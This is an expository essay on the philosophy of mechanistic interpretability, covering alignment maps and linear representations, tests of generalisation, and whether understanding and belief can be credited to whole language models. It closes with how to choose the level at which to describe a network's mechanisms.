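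Now we describe the circuit in new variables. Let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be 1 when D₁ and D₂ agree. This translation is one-to-one, and it makes the circuit match the three-comparison algorithm exactly. But to set B₁ to "different", we have to fix D₁ at 0 and also replace the rule for D₂, so that it gives "yes" exactly when the second pair differs. Only the change to D₂ affects the circuit's output.

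Geiger and colleagues say that the circuit can still meet Harding's criteria if we count an operation on the circuit, rather than a state of it, as the vehicle. That notion of a vehicle is too broad to support a claim about concepts. A representation is a state that the system uses because of the information it carries, and here D₁'s information has no effect until the experimenter rebuilds the circuit. The operation can still be useful to someone who only wants to control the output.

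Control may also be hard to achieve in practice. The proof assumes complete knowledge of the network and the algorithm, and the failure to match the "copy the first item" algorithm shows that a suitable map can be difficult to learn even when the network is tiny.

### Allowing only linear maps

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps. This relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which here means that networks encode the relevant variables in directions or other linear subspaces of their activations.

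Requiring the map to be linear rules out the method used to prove the theorem, which requires choosing separately where to send each unusual combination of coordinates. A rotation treats every activation in the same way, so it can't make such exceptions. Another reason to favour linear maps is that network layers typically multiply their inputs by a matrix, which can pick out a direction in a single step. Neuroscientists use a similar argument when they take linear decoding as a rough guide to what other brain areas could read out.

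However, the restriction can miss real representations. Geiger and colleagues describe work by Csordás and colleagues (2024) on small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store each symbol as a vector whose direction encodes the symbol's identity and whose size encodes its position in the sequence. The vectors for the same symbol at two positions lie along the same line, so no rotation can put the two positions in separate subspaces.

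It is less clear whether this happens in large language models. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was no known case of a pretrained large language model with a non-linear vehicle for a causal variable. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence of non-linear encoding, including the one that found circles for days of the week. Part of this disagreement is about what "non-linear" means. The weekday circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can separate that plane from the rest of the activation. The circle is therefore evidence against the idea that each concept has a single direction, but not against looking for concepts in linear subspaces.

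Linear maps also can't show whether networks encode concepts linearly. When the linear match got worse in the third layer of the same-or-different network, the comparisons may have been gone, or the network may have encoded them non-linearly. The non-linear maps don't help distinguish these explanations, because they matched every layer and also did well on untrained networks. It is risky to decide too early that an encoding is non-linear, since the Othello board's encoding looked non-linear until researchers changed the labels and found that it was linear.

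Researchers had the same argument about probes. A powerful probe may learn to compute a property that the network never made explicit, and a weak probe may miss an explicit one. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise and reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity. Sutter and colleagues say the argument was never resolved, and they expect the same trade-off with alignment maps.

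Linearity is therefore better as a default test for representation than as its definition. Finding a linear match in a trained model, but no comparable match in an untrained copy, is good evidence that the model makes the variable available to its later layers. Failing to find a linear match is weak evidence that the variable is absent.

### Testing the match on new inputs

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. For the indirect object identification task, they trained maps on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with different names. The maps failed to generalise, with low interchange-intervention accuracy. A map that captured a general representation of the order of the names should still work when the names change.

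This makes new inputs a useful test. If the map fails on them, the model might handle different names in different ways, or it might handle them all alike while the map learned something specific to the training names. Trying a simpler map on the same model could help distinguish these explanations.

Passing a test on new examples can also be weak evidence that a network uses the algorithm's concepts. The non-linear maps generalised to new examples of the same kind as their training data, even on networks with random weights. The test inputs therefore need to differ from the training data in a way that would make a map fail if it had only learned the answers.

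Generalisation also helps us describe the content correctly. The hand-built network matches the algorithm perfectly on inputs of 0 and 1, but its units can take any number as input. Give it 1000, 0, 1, 0. Both pairs differ, so the right answer is "yes". But p is 1000 and q is 1, so

y = 999 − 0.99 × 1001 = 8.01,

and the network answers "no". It makes this kind of mistake whenever one difference is more than 199 times the other. What h₁ and h₂ pass on to the next layer is *how far apart* the first two numbers are. With inputs of 0 and 1, that is equivalent to whether they are the same, and the algorithm's "same" seemed to be the right description. Wider inputs show that it was too coarse.

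*A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the general point with a model that has two binary inputs. A simpler model is a valid abstraction of it as long as the inputs are always equal, but makes a wrong prediction once they can differ. The post rejects the defense that the abstraction was only meant for equal inputs, because we study a system's inner workings partly to predict what it will do in cases we haven't seen.

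Geiger and colleagues agree that prediction matters. Suppose a child can do the same-or-different task with shapes and faces. If the child uses the three-comparison algorithm, we should expect them to succeed with arrows too, provided they can tell "up" from "down". If the child fails, whatever stood for sameness was probably limited to shapes and faces. Geiger and colleagues find it sensible to follow Shea, who argued in 2007 that we should attribute representations only when they help explain how a system generalises.

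They report that Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this kind in language models. Huang and colleagues located causal variables using only linear maps, and showed that these variables help predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar versions of a task, including versions where other prediction methods could fail. In one task, the model must judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and the unfamiliar version might give the price in Turkish lira. Roughly, models get such cases right when they fit the new input into the algorithm they already use.

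If the variables we found predict when the model succeeds and fails after the currency changes, that is stronger evidence than a high score on familiar swaps. An alignment map that contains the answers can make a model look as if it follows the algorithm, but the map doesn't affect what the model does by itself. Variables that predict that behavior are therefore probably part of how the model works.

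### How far to trust a score

Researchers can run only a sample of the possible swaps, so a reported score is an estimate. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides guarantees for such estimates. If a researcher decides in advance to run n randomly chosen swaps, then with 95 per cent confidence the estimate differs from the true average by no more than

√( log(40) / 2n ).

For 2,000 swaps, this is about 3 percentage points. But researchers often check results along the way and stop when the score looks good, which invalidates the guarantee. Asiaee therefore uses intervals that remain valid however often researchers check. The simplest version gives a margin of about 7 points for 2,000 swaps. A version that accounts for how much the results vary reduces this to about half a point in tests on GPT-2's circuit for indirect objects.

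The narrower margin reduces the number of tests needed. Asiaee measured how much of GPT-2's normal preference for the right name returns when an experimenter restores part of the circuit in a run on an altered prompt. Restoring 3 heads recovered an estimated 96.4 per cent, and restoring 13 recovered 97.2 per cent. With the wider margin, 2,000 tests were not enough to confirm that even the 13-head circuit recovers at least 95 per cent, whereas 357 were enough with the narrower one.

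The guarantee applies only to the kind of swap the researcher chose. Asiaee also compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a smaller version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each of these units had a 10 per cent chance of taking its value from another image, the two networks made the same prediction an estimated 99.0 per cent of the time. When the chance was 50 per cent, the figure fell to 68.9 per cent. Reporting only the first figure could mislead readers about how well the smaller network matches the original.

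Asiaee also says that an accurate estimate doesn't show that the proposed algorithm captures the network's causal structure. The method could certify the near-perfect scores of Sutter and colleagues' randomly initialised language models, because those scores really are that high.

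## When can understanding be credited to the whole model?

A good account of the algorithm inside a network describes how the network gets its answers. People usually attribute understanding and belief to the model itself, as when they say that Claude understands addition or believes Paris is in France, though they sometimes attribute them to a circuit instead. Long before language models existed, philosophers were arguing about what, if anything, such words properly describe.

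### Can part of a brain think?

Neuroscientists often write that the hippocampus remembers or that the brain makes guesses. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker call this the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. They argue that only a person or an animal can remember or guess. We judge whether someone is thinking by what they say and do, for example when they hesitate or correct themselves. A hippocampus doesn't speak or behave in these ways, so nothing it did could show that it was remembering. They conclude that "the hippocampus remembers" is nonsense rather than false, and that "the hippocampus does not remember" is also nonsense.

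In his reply, *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology* (2007), Daniel Dennett agrees that the person feels pain, not the brain, a distinction he had drawn himself in 1969. But he thinks that parts can have lesser versions of the whole's capacities. In an example he has used elsewhere, a small child who says that her father is a doctor only partly believes it, because she has little idea what doctors do. Part of a brain might likewise partly guess or partly decide. Dennett thinks these partial capacities make it possible for science to explain intelligence, by dividing a clever system into less clever parts, and dividing those again, until a simple machine could do each job.

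Bennett and Hacker allow scientists to give an old word a new sense, provided they stop drawing conclusions from the old one. Saying "this circuit understands addition" is misleading, even if we mean that it understands only a little. Someone who understands addition can usually explain a sum or spot another person's mistake, and a circuit that adds numbers can do neither. Dennett's style of explanation requires only theernest description "this circuit adds numbers", which reports the same finding without implying those abilities.

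"This feature represents X" is much safer, because a thing doesn't have to be a creature to represent something. A fuel gauge represents how full the tank is. Bennett and Hacker object to talk of "maps" in the brain because a map's readers have to understand its conventions, and nobody in the brain reads one. But under Harding's criteria for representation, later layers have to respond to the information a state carries, and no reader has to understand it. A researcher can therefore accept the whole charge and still say that a direction in BERT represents plural subjects.

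Denying understanding to a circuit is no reason to credit the model with it, though. That needs an argument of its own.

### The man in the room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) describes a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out the characters the rules specify, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

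According to the systems reply to Searle, the man is only one part of the system that answers the questions. The system also includes the rule book and his notes, and it may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle responds that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The rejoinder assumes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing within him does. The philosopher Jack Copeland has pointed out that this doesn't follow. A person can't divide, for example, but their cells can. We also can't infer that a whole lacks a capacity because one of its parts lacks it, since an assembly line can build a car even though no single worker on it can. The systems reply shows only that the man's ignorance leaves the question open. It doesn't answer Searle's other argument,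 that rules about the shapes of symbols can never supply their meanings.

In a language model, the chip that multiplies the matrices is like the man in Searle's story, and its failure to understand is not evidence about whether the model understands. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* makes a related point about what it calls the re-description fallacy. Saying that a model "only predicts the next word" or "only multiplies matrices" redescribes what it does without identifying the mechanism. In Searle's story, identifying the mechanism would mean finding out what is in the rule book.

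### A machine that looks up every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an hour-long typed conversation with a judge. People can type only finitely many things in an hour, so programmers could in principle list every sensible conversation of that length. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and returns the next line. The machine would talk as sensibly as a person, but Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster.

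No such list could fit in the universe, and some philosophers doubt that we can learn much from an impossible machine. For small tasks, however, the list is easy to build. A table can hold all 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums on a clock with 113 hours, where the count starts again at 0 after 112. A network that works out the sums and a table that stores them would give the same answer to every sum, so if only the network understands this kind of addition, no behavioural test will reveal it.

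### From a state to a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking inside the model for a state that marks a sentence as true or false, and that the model uses along with other information to decide what to output. They think that if researchers found such a state, it would make sense to say that the model has beliefs. On this view, the belief belongs to the whole model even though the state is in a part of it.

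They set four standards, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** On questions where we expect the model to know the answer, most of the sentences marked as true are true.
- **Coherence.** The marks are consistent with each other, cover logical combinations of sentences, and don't change when someone rephrases a sentence.
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading the marks works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
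- **Use.** The marks guide what the model does.

If p(s) is how strongly the model marks sentence s as true, on a scale from 0 to 1, coherence requires at least that

p(s) + p(not s) ≈ 1 and p(s and t) ≤ p(s).

Researchers can check whether a model's confidence is coherent without knowing the correct answer. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model that is 70 per cent confident that it is even should be 30 per cent confident that it is odd.

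Accuracy alone is not enough because other properties, such as "most Westerners believe it" or "it is easy to verify online", coincide with truth on any list of well-established facts. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that such properties can also satisfy coherence. Use can help to separate truth from another property if researchers edit the marks on sentences where the two differ.

Uniformity across subjects is the strongest reason to credit understanding to the whole model rather than to one part of it. If an internal mark of truth works only for sentences about the locations of cities, it might belong to a mechanism for geography. If the same mark also works for sentences about numbers and people, and guides the model's answers about all three, it is more natural to say that the model takes the marked sentences to be true.

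A model might have beliefs even if we found no such mark inside it. Donald Davidson and David Lewis held that a person's beliefs are whichever ones make the best sense of the person as a whole, and Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief require no internal mark. They looked inside language models partly because the models made no long-term plans and could act only by producing words, which left little behaviour to interpret. That reason is weaker now that models carry out long tasks as agents, but we can still observe a model's activations far more completely than a person's brain activity.

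Chalmers (2025) explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* why knowing which features are active isn't enough to know what a model believes. If features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for largeness are active, the model might be representing that the bridge is large or that it isn't, and we can't tell which from the features alone. Even if we knew the proposition, we still wouldn't know the model's attitude to it. A model that represents that a war has begun might believe it, want it, or be supposing it for the sake of argument.

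Chalmers also distinguishes active judgments, which would be in a network's activations, from standing beliefs, which would be in its weights. For example, a person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep. A model that isn't processing any text has no activations to probe, so evidence of a standing belief has to come from how the weights would process many different inputs.

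An experiment on attitudes could compare a prompt stating that Paris is in Italy with one asking the model to suppose that it is. The same proposition might be active in both cases. But a supposition should affect only the answers given within it, so the model should treat Paris as being in France again when it later gives travel directions.

Belief and desire may also be too crude for AI systems, and Chalmers suggests that researchers develop more general attitudes. A thermostat has two such attitudes when it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. We can attribute these without deciding whether the thermostat has a mind, but we learn much less about it than we would by calling its representation a belief.

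Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, take a first step in Chalmers's programme by assigning propositions to individual neurons. A neuron's activity counts as a reason for or against a proposition, such as "the image shows a 3", with a strength of

½ log (odds of the proposition after taking the neuron into account / odds before).

In a network that recognises handwritten digits, researchers changed the activity of the 20 neurons in one layer that counted most strongly against a given digit. For every digit except 1, this always stopped the network from giving that digit as its answer. Getting the network to give a chosen digit was harder, and worked about 60 per cent of the time for most digits. On their theory, an agent adds up all its available reasons before forming a belief. A neuron may therefore count in favour of "3" in a network that answers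 "8", and it would be wrong to credit the network with the neuron's proposition.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models can have something like understanding, which they take to consist in grasping connections. They distinguish three tiers:

| Tier | What the model connects | What does the connecting |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of the same thing | A feature |
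| State of the world | Different things, through facts about them | Links between features |
| Principled | Many facts, through a rule | A circuit |

An example of conceptual understanding is a feature for eyes that responds to words for eyes in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley face, and to code that draws eyes. Weights could encode a fact by linking a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to one for being in San Francisco, so that the first activates the second. Facts can also change as the model reads, as the board does in the Othello network.

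Their main example of the third tier is addition on the 113-hour clock. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on some of the sums and tested it on the rest. Given 55 and 71, it should answer 13, because 126 − 113 = 13.

The trained network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network stores its sine and cosine. It then combines the angles with rules familiar from school trigonometry:

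cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Sums above 112 wrap around automatically, because a full turn leads back to the start. Finally, each possible answer c gets a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With a single frequency, other answers come too close to the maximum. The network therefore adds up the scores from five. Two are enough to show why this works. With k = 1 and k = 40, the scores for 55 + 71 would include:

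| Answer | Score for k = 1 | Score for k = 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −0.608 | 0.39 |
| 78 | −0.890 | 0.998 | 0.11 |

The low frequency barely distinguishes 13 from 14, and the high frequency barely distinguishes 13 from 78, but only the right answer scores high on both.

Early in training, before it worked this way, the network got all its training sums right but did badly on new ones, as a table of the training sums would. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. In these experiments, it depended on weight decay, a penalty on large weights that favours compact solutions.

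At different points in training, Nanda and colleagues ablated either the trigonometric circuit, leaving whatever the network had memorised, or everything except the circuit. They found that the network first memorised the sums and then formed the circuit, after which weight decay removed the memorised answers. Accuracy jumped in this last phase, when the circuit was already in place.

For a while, then, the network contained a circuit that embodied the principle, but the network still got most new sums wrong because the memorised material interfered. Anyone who found the circuit at that point and concluded that the network understood this kind of addition would have been mistaken. Even if a component meets every test for representation or for belonging to a mechanism, the model may lack the capacity until that component controls its answers.

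Even the finished network has a narrow claim to understanding. Its weights are fixed for a 113-hour clock, so it can't handle one with 114 hours. Beckmann and Queloz call this crystallised understanding, as opposed to fluid understanding, which can work out a new principle when a problem requires one. A pocket calculator also follows a general rule for addition, and few people would say that it understands arithmetic. Unlike the calculator, the network learned its rule from examples. But once trained, its circuit works much as a calculator's does, and it is debatable whether having learned the rule should make the difference.

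### When several mechanisms answer at once

Large models seldom end up with a single mechanism as neatly as this network did. Beckmann and Queloz regard this as the main complication for their own view. When a Claude model adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the sum is around 92, while others compute that it ends in 95 and that it ends in 5. Together, they produce the answer. The Othello network has a model of the board but also relies on rules of thumb. For example, some of its neurons track how far the game has progressed and favour moves typical of that stage.

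Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised text and shallow shortcuts to general rules. They cite Merullo and colleagues (2025), who separated weights that matter across many inputs from weights that matter only for particular ones. Removing the second group suppressed word-for-word recitation and answers to factual questions from memory, but largely spared logical reasoning and questions about a supplied text.

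Mechanisms that respond to an argument's content sometimes override a circuit that correctly processes its logical form. Beckmann and Queloz report studies of syllogisms in which the two competed. A model was less likely to accept an argument that all apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, and therefore all apples are institutions than an equally valid argument that apples are fruits.

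People also use shortcuts, so a shortcut alone can't disqualify a model from understanding. But Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases, and they have seen only scattered signs of such control in language models. They therefore withhold the trust that we would give a person with the same record of correct answers, although they still think it can be accurate to say that a model understands.

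The evidence better supports a more limited claim, that the model has a mechanism for judging arguments by their form. Finding a circuit for logical form doesn't show that the model understands validity in general, or that it used the circuit for a particular answer. Having several mechanisms is less of a problem in the addition example, because they all contribute to the right sum. In syllogisms, the shortcut can override the principle, and we need to know how often it does.

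### Experiments on the whole model

Since nobody can change what a model does without changing its parts, an experiment on the whole has to begin with the input. For syllogisms, researchers could write four versions of each argument: valid or invalid, with plausible or implausible content. A model that judges by form should accept both valid versions equally often and reject both invalid ones. The difference

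(acceptance of valid, plausible arguments) − (acceptance of valid, implausible arguments)

measures how much the content interferes. Repeating the test with the form circuit ablated would show how much of the model's success depends on it.

Systematically varying a test also helps when the training data may contain its answers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* reports that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories that test whether the reader understands that someone else has a false belief. It did much worse after small changes to the stories, even though the same reasoning still gave the right answer. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so its failures are weak evidence about current models, but we can test any model this way. The paper also warns that a test designed for people relies on assumptions about how people pass it, so a model that passes by another route may lack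 the ability the test was meant to measure.

Failures can also mislead, since a model may fail because the prompt was unclear or because it was continuing a story in which a character gives wrong answers. In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), Jacqueline Harding, who proposed the three criteria for representation, and Nathaniel Sharadin argue, roughly, that a model is capable of doing something if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". On this view, one lucky success is not enough, and a failure counts against the model only if it had a fair chance to succeed.

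On this account, the addition network lacked the capability when its circuit first formed, since it would have kept failing at new sums. For syllogisms, researchers could instruct the model to ignore whether the statements are true and judge only the form. If content then stops affecting the model's answers, the model has the capability but doesn't always use it. If content still affects the answers under every reasonable instruction, the model has a circuit that it can't reliably use.

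Block's machine would reliably succeed at conversation, so it is capable of conversing, but that isn't enough to show that it understands. Crediting a model with understanding requires evidence that it succeeds reliably, which behavioural tests provide, and evidence that the success comes from a suitable mechanism, which requires interventions on the model's parts.

### Information that the whole model can use

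Another reason to hesitate before crediting a model with what one of its parts represents is that the information might be available only to a single narrow process. In people, for example, the processes that keep us upright use information about our joints that we can't report or reason with.

Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that many specialised processes in the brain work separately, and that a small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace where all of them can use it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They began with states that the model could put into words. For each layer ℓ, they estimated how a small change in the residual stream h affects the final layer, at the same word or any later one, averaged over a thousand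 texts:

J = average of (∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ).

Combining J with the step that turns the final layer into words gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few of these directions the J-space. In the middle layers, about 25 directions are typically active at once, and they account for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations.

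These directions also affected answers that didn't name the concept. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8 without mentioning a spider. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in its activations, it answered 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step like this, swapping the concepts produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time.

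To test whether many processes read the same state, they replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. The same edit changed all three answers to those for China. Across 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 gave the expected answer, and doubling the edit's strength raised this to 101. Countries worked best and numbers poorly, perhaps because these directions capture the model's representations of numbers badly. The results are good evidence that some information is widely available, but not that every concept the model uses is.

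The effect depended mostly on the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues also found the hidden step by averaging activations over prompts that implied it, then split the result into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Exchanging the J-space part changed the answer in 61 per cent of cases. The remainder contained most of the variance, but exchanging it changed the answer in only 28 per cent of cases, and in 6 per cent when they held the relevant J-space values fixed.

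Other abilities didn't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The results were similar across eight passages.

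Removing the ten most active J-space directions at each word had a similarly uneven effect. Performance barely fell on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions, but accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero at the strongest setting. Performance on maths problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

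In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) hold that being conscious of information consists in that information entering such a workspace. They require a conscious machine to make information available for flexible use throughout the system and to be able to monitor itself. They find it exciting that an analogue of the workspace may have emerged in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences. The swaps are evidence about what information the model can use, and someone can accept those results while rejecting Dehaene and Naccache's theory of consciousness.

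The results also don't amount to a list of the model's beliefs. Gurnee and colleagues point out that finding "spider", "legs" and "eight" together doesn't show how the model relates them. This is the distinction Chalmers describes between concepts and propositions. The method finds only concepts with one-token names, so it may miss much of what is widely available in the model.

The Spanish passage makes it hard to give a single answer about what the model believes. After the exchange, the model says that the text is French and reasons accordingly, yet continues it in Spanish. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, one state guides its reports and another guides its writing. If we say that the model believes the passage is French, we can correctly predict what it will say about the passage, but not which language it will use to continue it.

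## How should the level of a claim be chosen when levels disagree?

About a tenth of the way through the training of Pythia-160m, a small language model, one of its attention heads stopped copying names. The model could still complete sentences like the one about Mary and John, because other heads had taken over the copying. Someone studying individual heads would conclude that the mechanism had changed, while someone studying the algorithm would conclude that it had stayed the same.

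When results at different levels conflict, some researchers look for the one correct way to divide a network, some choose the level that suits their purpose, and some treat the level as a hypothesis to test.

### One correct way to divide a network

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) ask how best to carve a neural network "at its joints". The image comes from Plato, who compared good classification to a butcher cutting at the joints. It suggests that a network has natural parts, whether or not anyone has found them.

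Sharkey and colleagues doubt that these parts are neurons or attention heads, since many of those respond to unrelated things, and they think whole layers are too coarse. Sparse autoencoders looked more promising, but when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has not yet agreed on basic units.

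Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that the network's own neurons were the units all along. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of neuron responses had one main function. Many apparent mixtures had developed from a single theme. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

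Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and admits that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Even if it is right, it doesn't determine which level explains a behaviour. Cammarata trained image classifiers of different sizes. A small one might have a single neuron for cars, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. Every neuron in the larger network may be easy to interpret, but "car" corresponds to a group of them.

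### Different levels for different purposes

Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that there is one correct decomposition. They think that mechanisms contain other mechanisms, as in Craver's levels, and that no level is more real than the others. On this view, a feature, the circuit that contains it and the model that contains the circuit can all be part of good explanations.

Which level matters most depends largely on the researchers' goal, such as controlling a model's outputs or understanding how it generalises. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Philosophers call this position explanatory pluralism. It makes feature splitting less worrying, since a pluralist doesn't expect a single correct list of features.

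Under pluralism, the purpose determines which question to ask, but a description is acceptable only if experiments support it. Someone who wants to stop Pythia from producing plural verbs can look for a feature to edit, but they still have to test whether editing 0:mlp:134 works.

The two positions are closer than they seem. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. By that standard, two decompositions that serve those goals equally well are equally good. The search for joints then rests on the hypothesis that one decomposition will be best for nearly every goal. Researchers could test this by checking whether the units that are best for editing a model are also best for predicting its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

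### Treating the level as a hypothesis

Hu and colleagues observe that researchers tend to assume a behaviour is organised at whatever level their method gave a promising result. For example, those who train sparse autoencoders explain the behaviour in terms of features, while those who ablate heads explain it in terms of heads. Hu and colleagues propose five principles to guard against this and warn that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it.

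Applied to plural subjects, the principles are:

1. **Treat the object of study as a hypothesis.** Say exactly which behaviour needs explaining, then check the neighbouring levels. Someone who finds a plural neuron should check whether the other neurons can do the job as a group. Someone who finds a plural direction should check whether a few neurons account for it.
2. **Separate the information a state contains from the information later steps use.** A probe that detects plurals shows only the former.
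3. **Separate causal relevance from causal role.** If a head is supposed to copy the subject's number to the last word, altering it should change the number information at that word and leave other information there alone.
4. **Separate roles from organisation.** Once several parts have roles, work out how those roles depend on each other by disturbing one and measuring the next.
5. **Look for what stays the same, then revisit the first choice.** Repeat the work with other prompts, training runs and models, and see which description survives.

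Researchers need not follow the principles in order or search every possible level. The fifth principle lets the evidence overturn the original choice of level. For example, Gerasimov and colleagues compared GPT-2 autoencoders and found that some features changed from run to run but the subspace they occupied largely recurred, which is a reason to move from the single direction to the subspace. In other cases, the evidence might support the original level or show that different levels capture different parts of the mechanism.

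But the most stable description is not always the best one. "It matches verbs to their subjects" is true of every model that can do the task, and doesn't explain how any of them does it. We also need a way to recognise when a description is too abstract.

### Enough detail and no more

Stephen Yablo's example of the bird that pecks at anything red comes from a 1992 paper on what he called proportionality. A cause is proportional to its effect if it includes enough to bring about the effect and nothing more. For the bird, "crimson" is too specific and "coloured" is too general. James Woodward later restated the idea in terms of interventions. On his version, we should prefer a description that specifies when the effect would have been different and leaves out distinctions that don't affect it.

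Imagine a model with three plural features, one for people, one for objects and one for animals. Each is either on or off. The model gives the plural verb a probability of 0.9 if at least one is on and 0.1 if none is. "The farmers" turns on only the people feature. What caused the plural verb?

The three features have eight possible settings, of which seven give 0.9 and one gives 0.1. We can compare four descriptions of the cause:

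| Description | What it predicts | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The exact setting of all three features | The right probability every time | Seven of its eight values predict the same thing |
| Whether the people feature is on | On: 0.9. Off: 0.9 in three settings, 0.1 in one | Too specific, since another feature would do |
| Whether at least one plural feature is on | Yes: 0.9. No: 0.1 | None |
| Whether the layer is active | 0.9 in seven settings, 0.1 in one | The layer is active for every noun |

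Proportionality selects the group of three features. But ablating the people feature in "The farmers" would lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, so a researcher who tested only sentences about people would think that this feature alone explained plural agreement. Replacing "farmers" with "lamps" would correct the mistake, because the people feature would turn off and the probability would stay at 0.9.

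The answer changes if we ask about a different effect. Suppose the model continues "The farmers" with "who" when the people feature is on and with "which" when it is off. The group is too coarse to explain this choice, and the single feature is the proportional cause. Pluralists are therefore right that the best level depends on the question, but proportionality leaves much less room for choice once we fix the effect and the range of inputs.

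It identifies a cause, however, and not necessarily a vehicle. Suppose the three features are perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and v₃, each of length 1, and a later neuron reads the activation x along their sum:

r = v₁ + v₂ + v₃, and the neuron computes r · x.

The result is 1 for "farmers", 1 for "lamps" and 0 for a singular noun. The network treats the three features alike, and r is a good candidate for the vehicle of "plural". But the features might instead affect the verb by three separate routes, each depending on only one feature's direction. Then "at least one is on" is an accurate summary, although nothing later in the network responds to the features as a group.

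We could distinguish these cases by removing the part of the activation that lies along r. The neuron that reads r would then always get 0, so the model would lose the plural for every kind of noun, whereas separate routes would each still receive two-thirds of their original signal.

Proportionality also needs a limit on which descriptions we may use. We could describe any layer as being "in a state from which the model will produce a plural verb". This description is perfectly proportional but uninformative, because we have to run the rest of the model to know when it applies. Unrestricted alignment maps have a similar problem, because they can match a network to any algorithm for its task.

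### The same algorithm in changing components

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied Pythia models at many points during training on 300 billion tokens. Head 6 in layer 4 of Pythia-160m began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for predicting the next item in a sequence lost that role just as a head in the last layer became stronger at the same task.

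To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, they worked out the model's indirect object circuit at the end of training and divided it into three steps. At each earlier checkpoint they then measured, for each step,

share = (effect of ablating the heads thought to perform the step) / (effect of ablating all the components that could affect it).

The shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that directly favour the right name. They didn't shift sharply when individual heads changed roles. The pattern was similar in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

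Tigges and colleagues chose the heads at each checkpoint by what each head did, so their method allowed the set of heads to change. It did not guarantee high shares, though, and a switch to a different algorithm should have lowered them. The bigger limitation is that they tested the algorithm's stability on only this one circuit, in models that shared a design and training data. They warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

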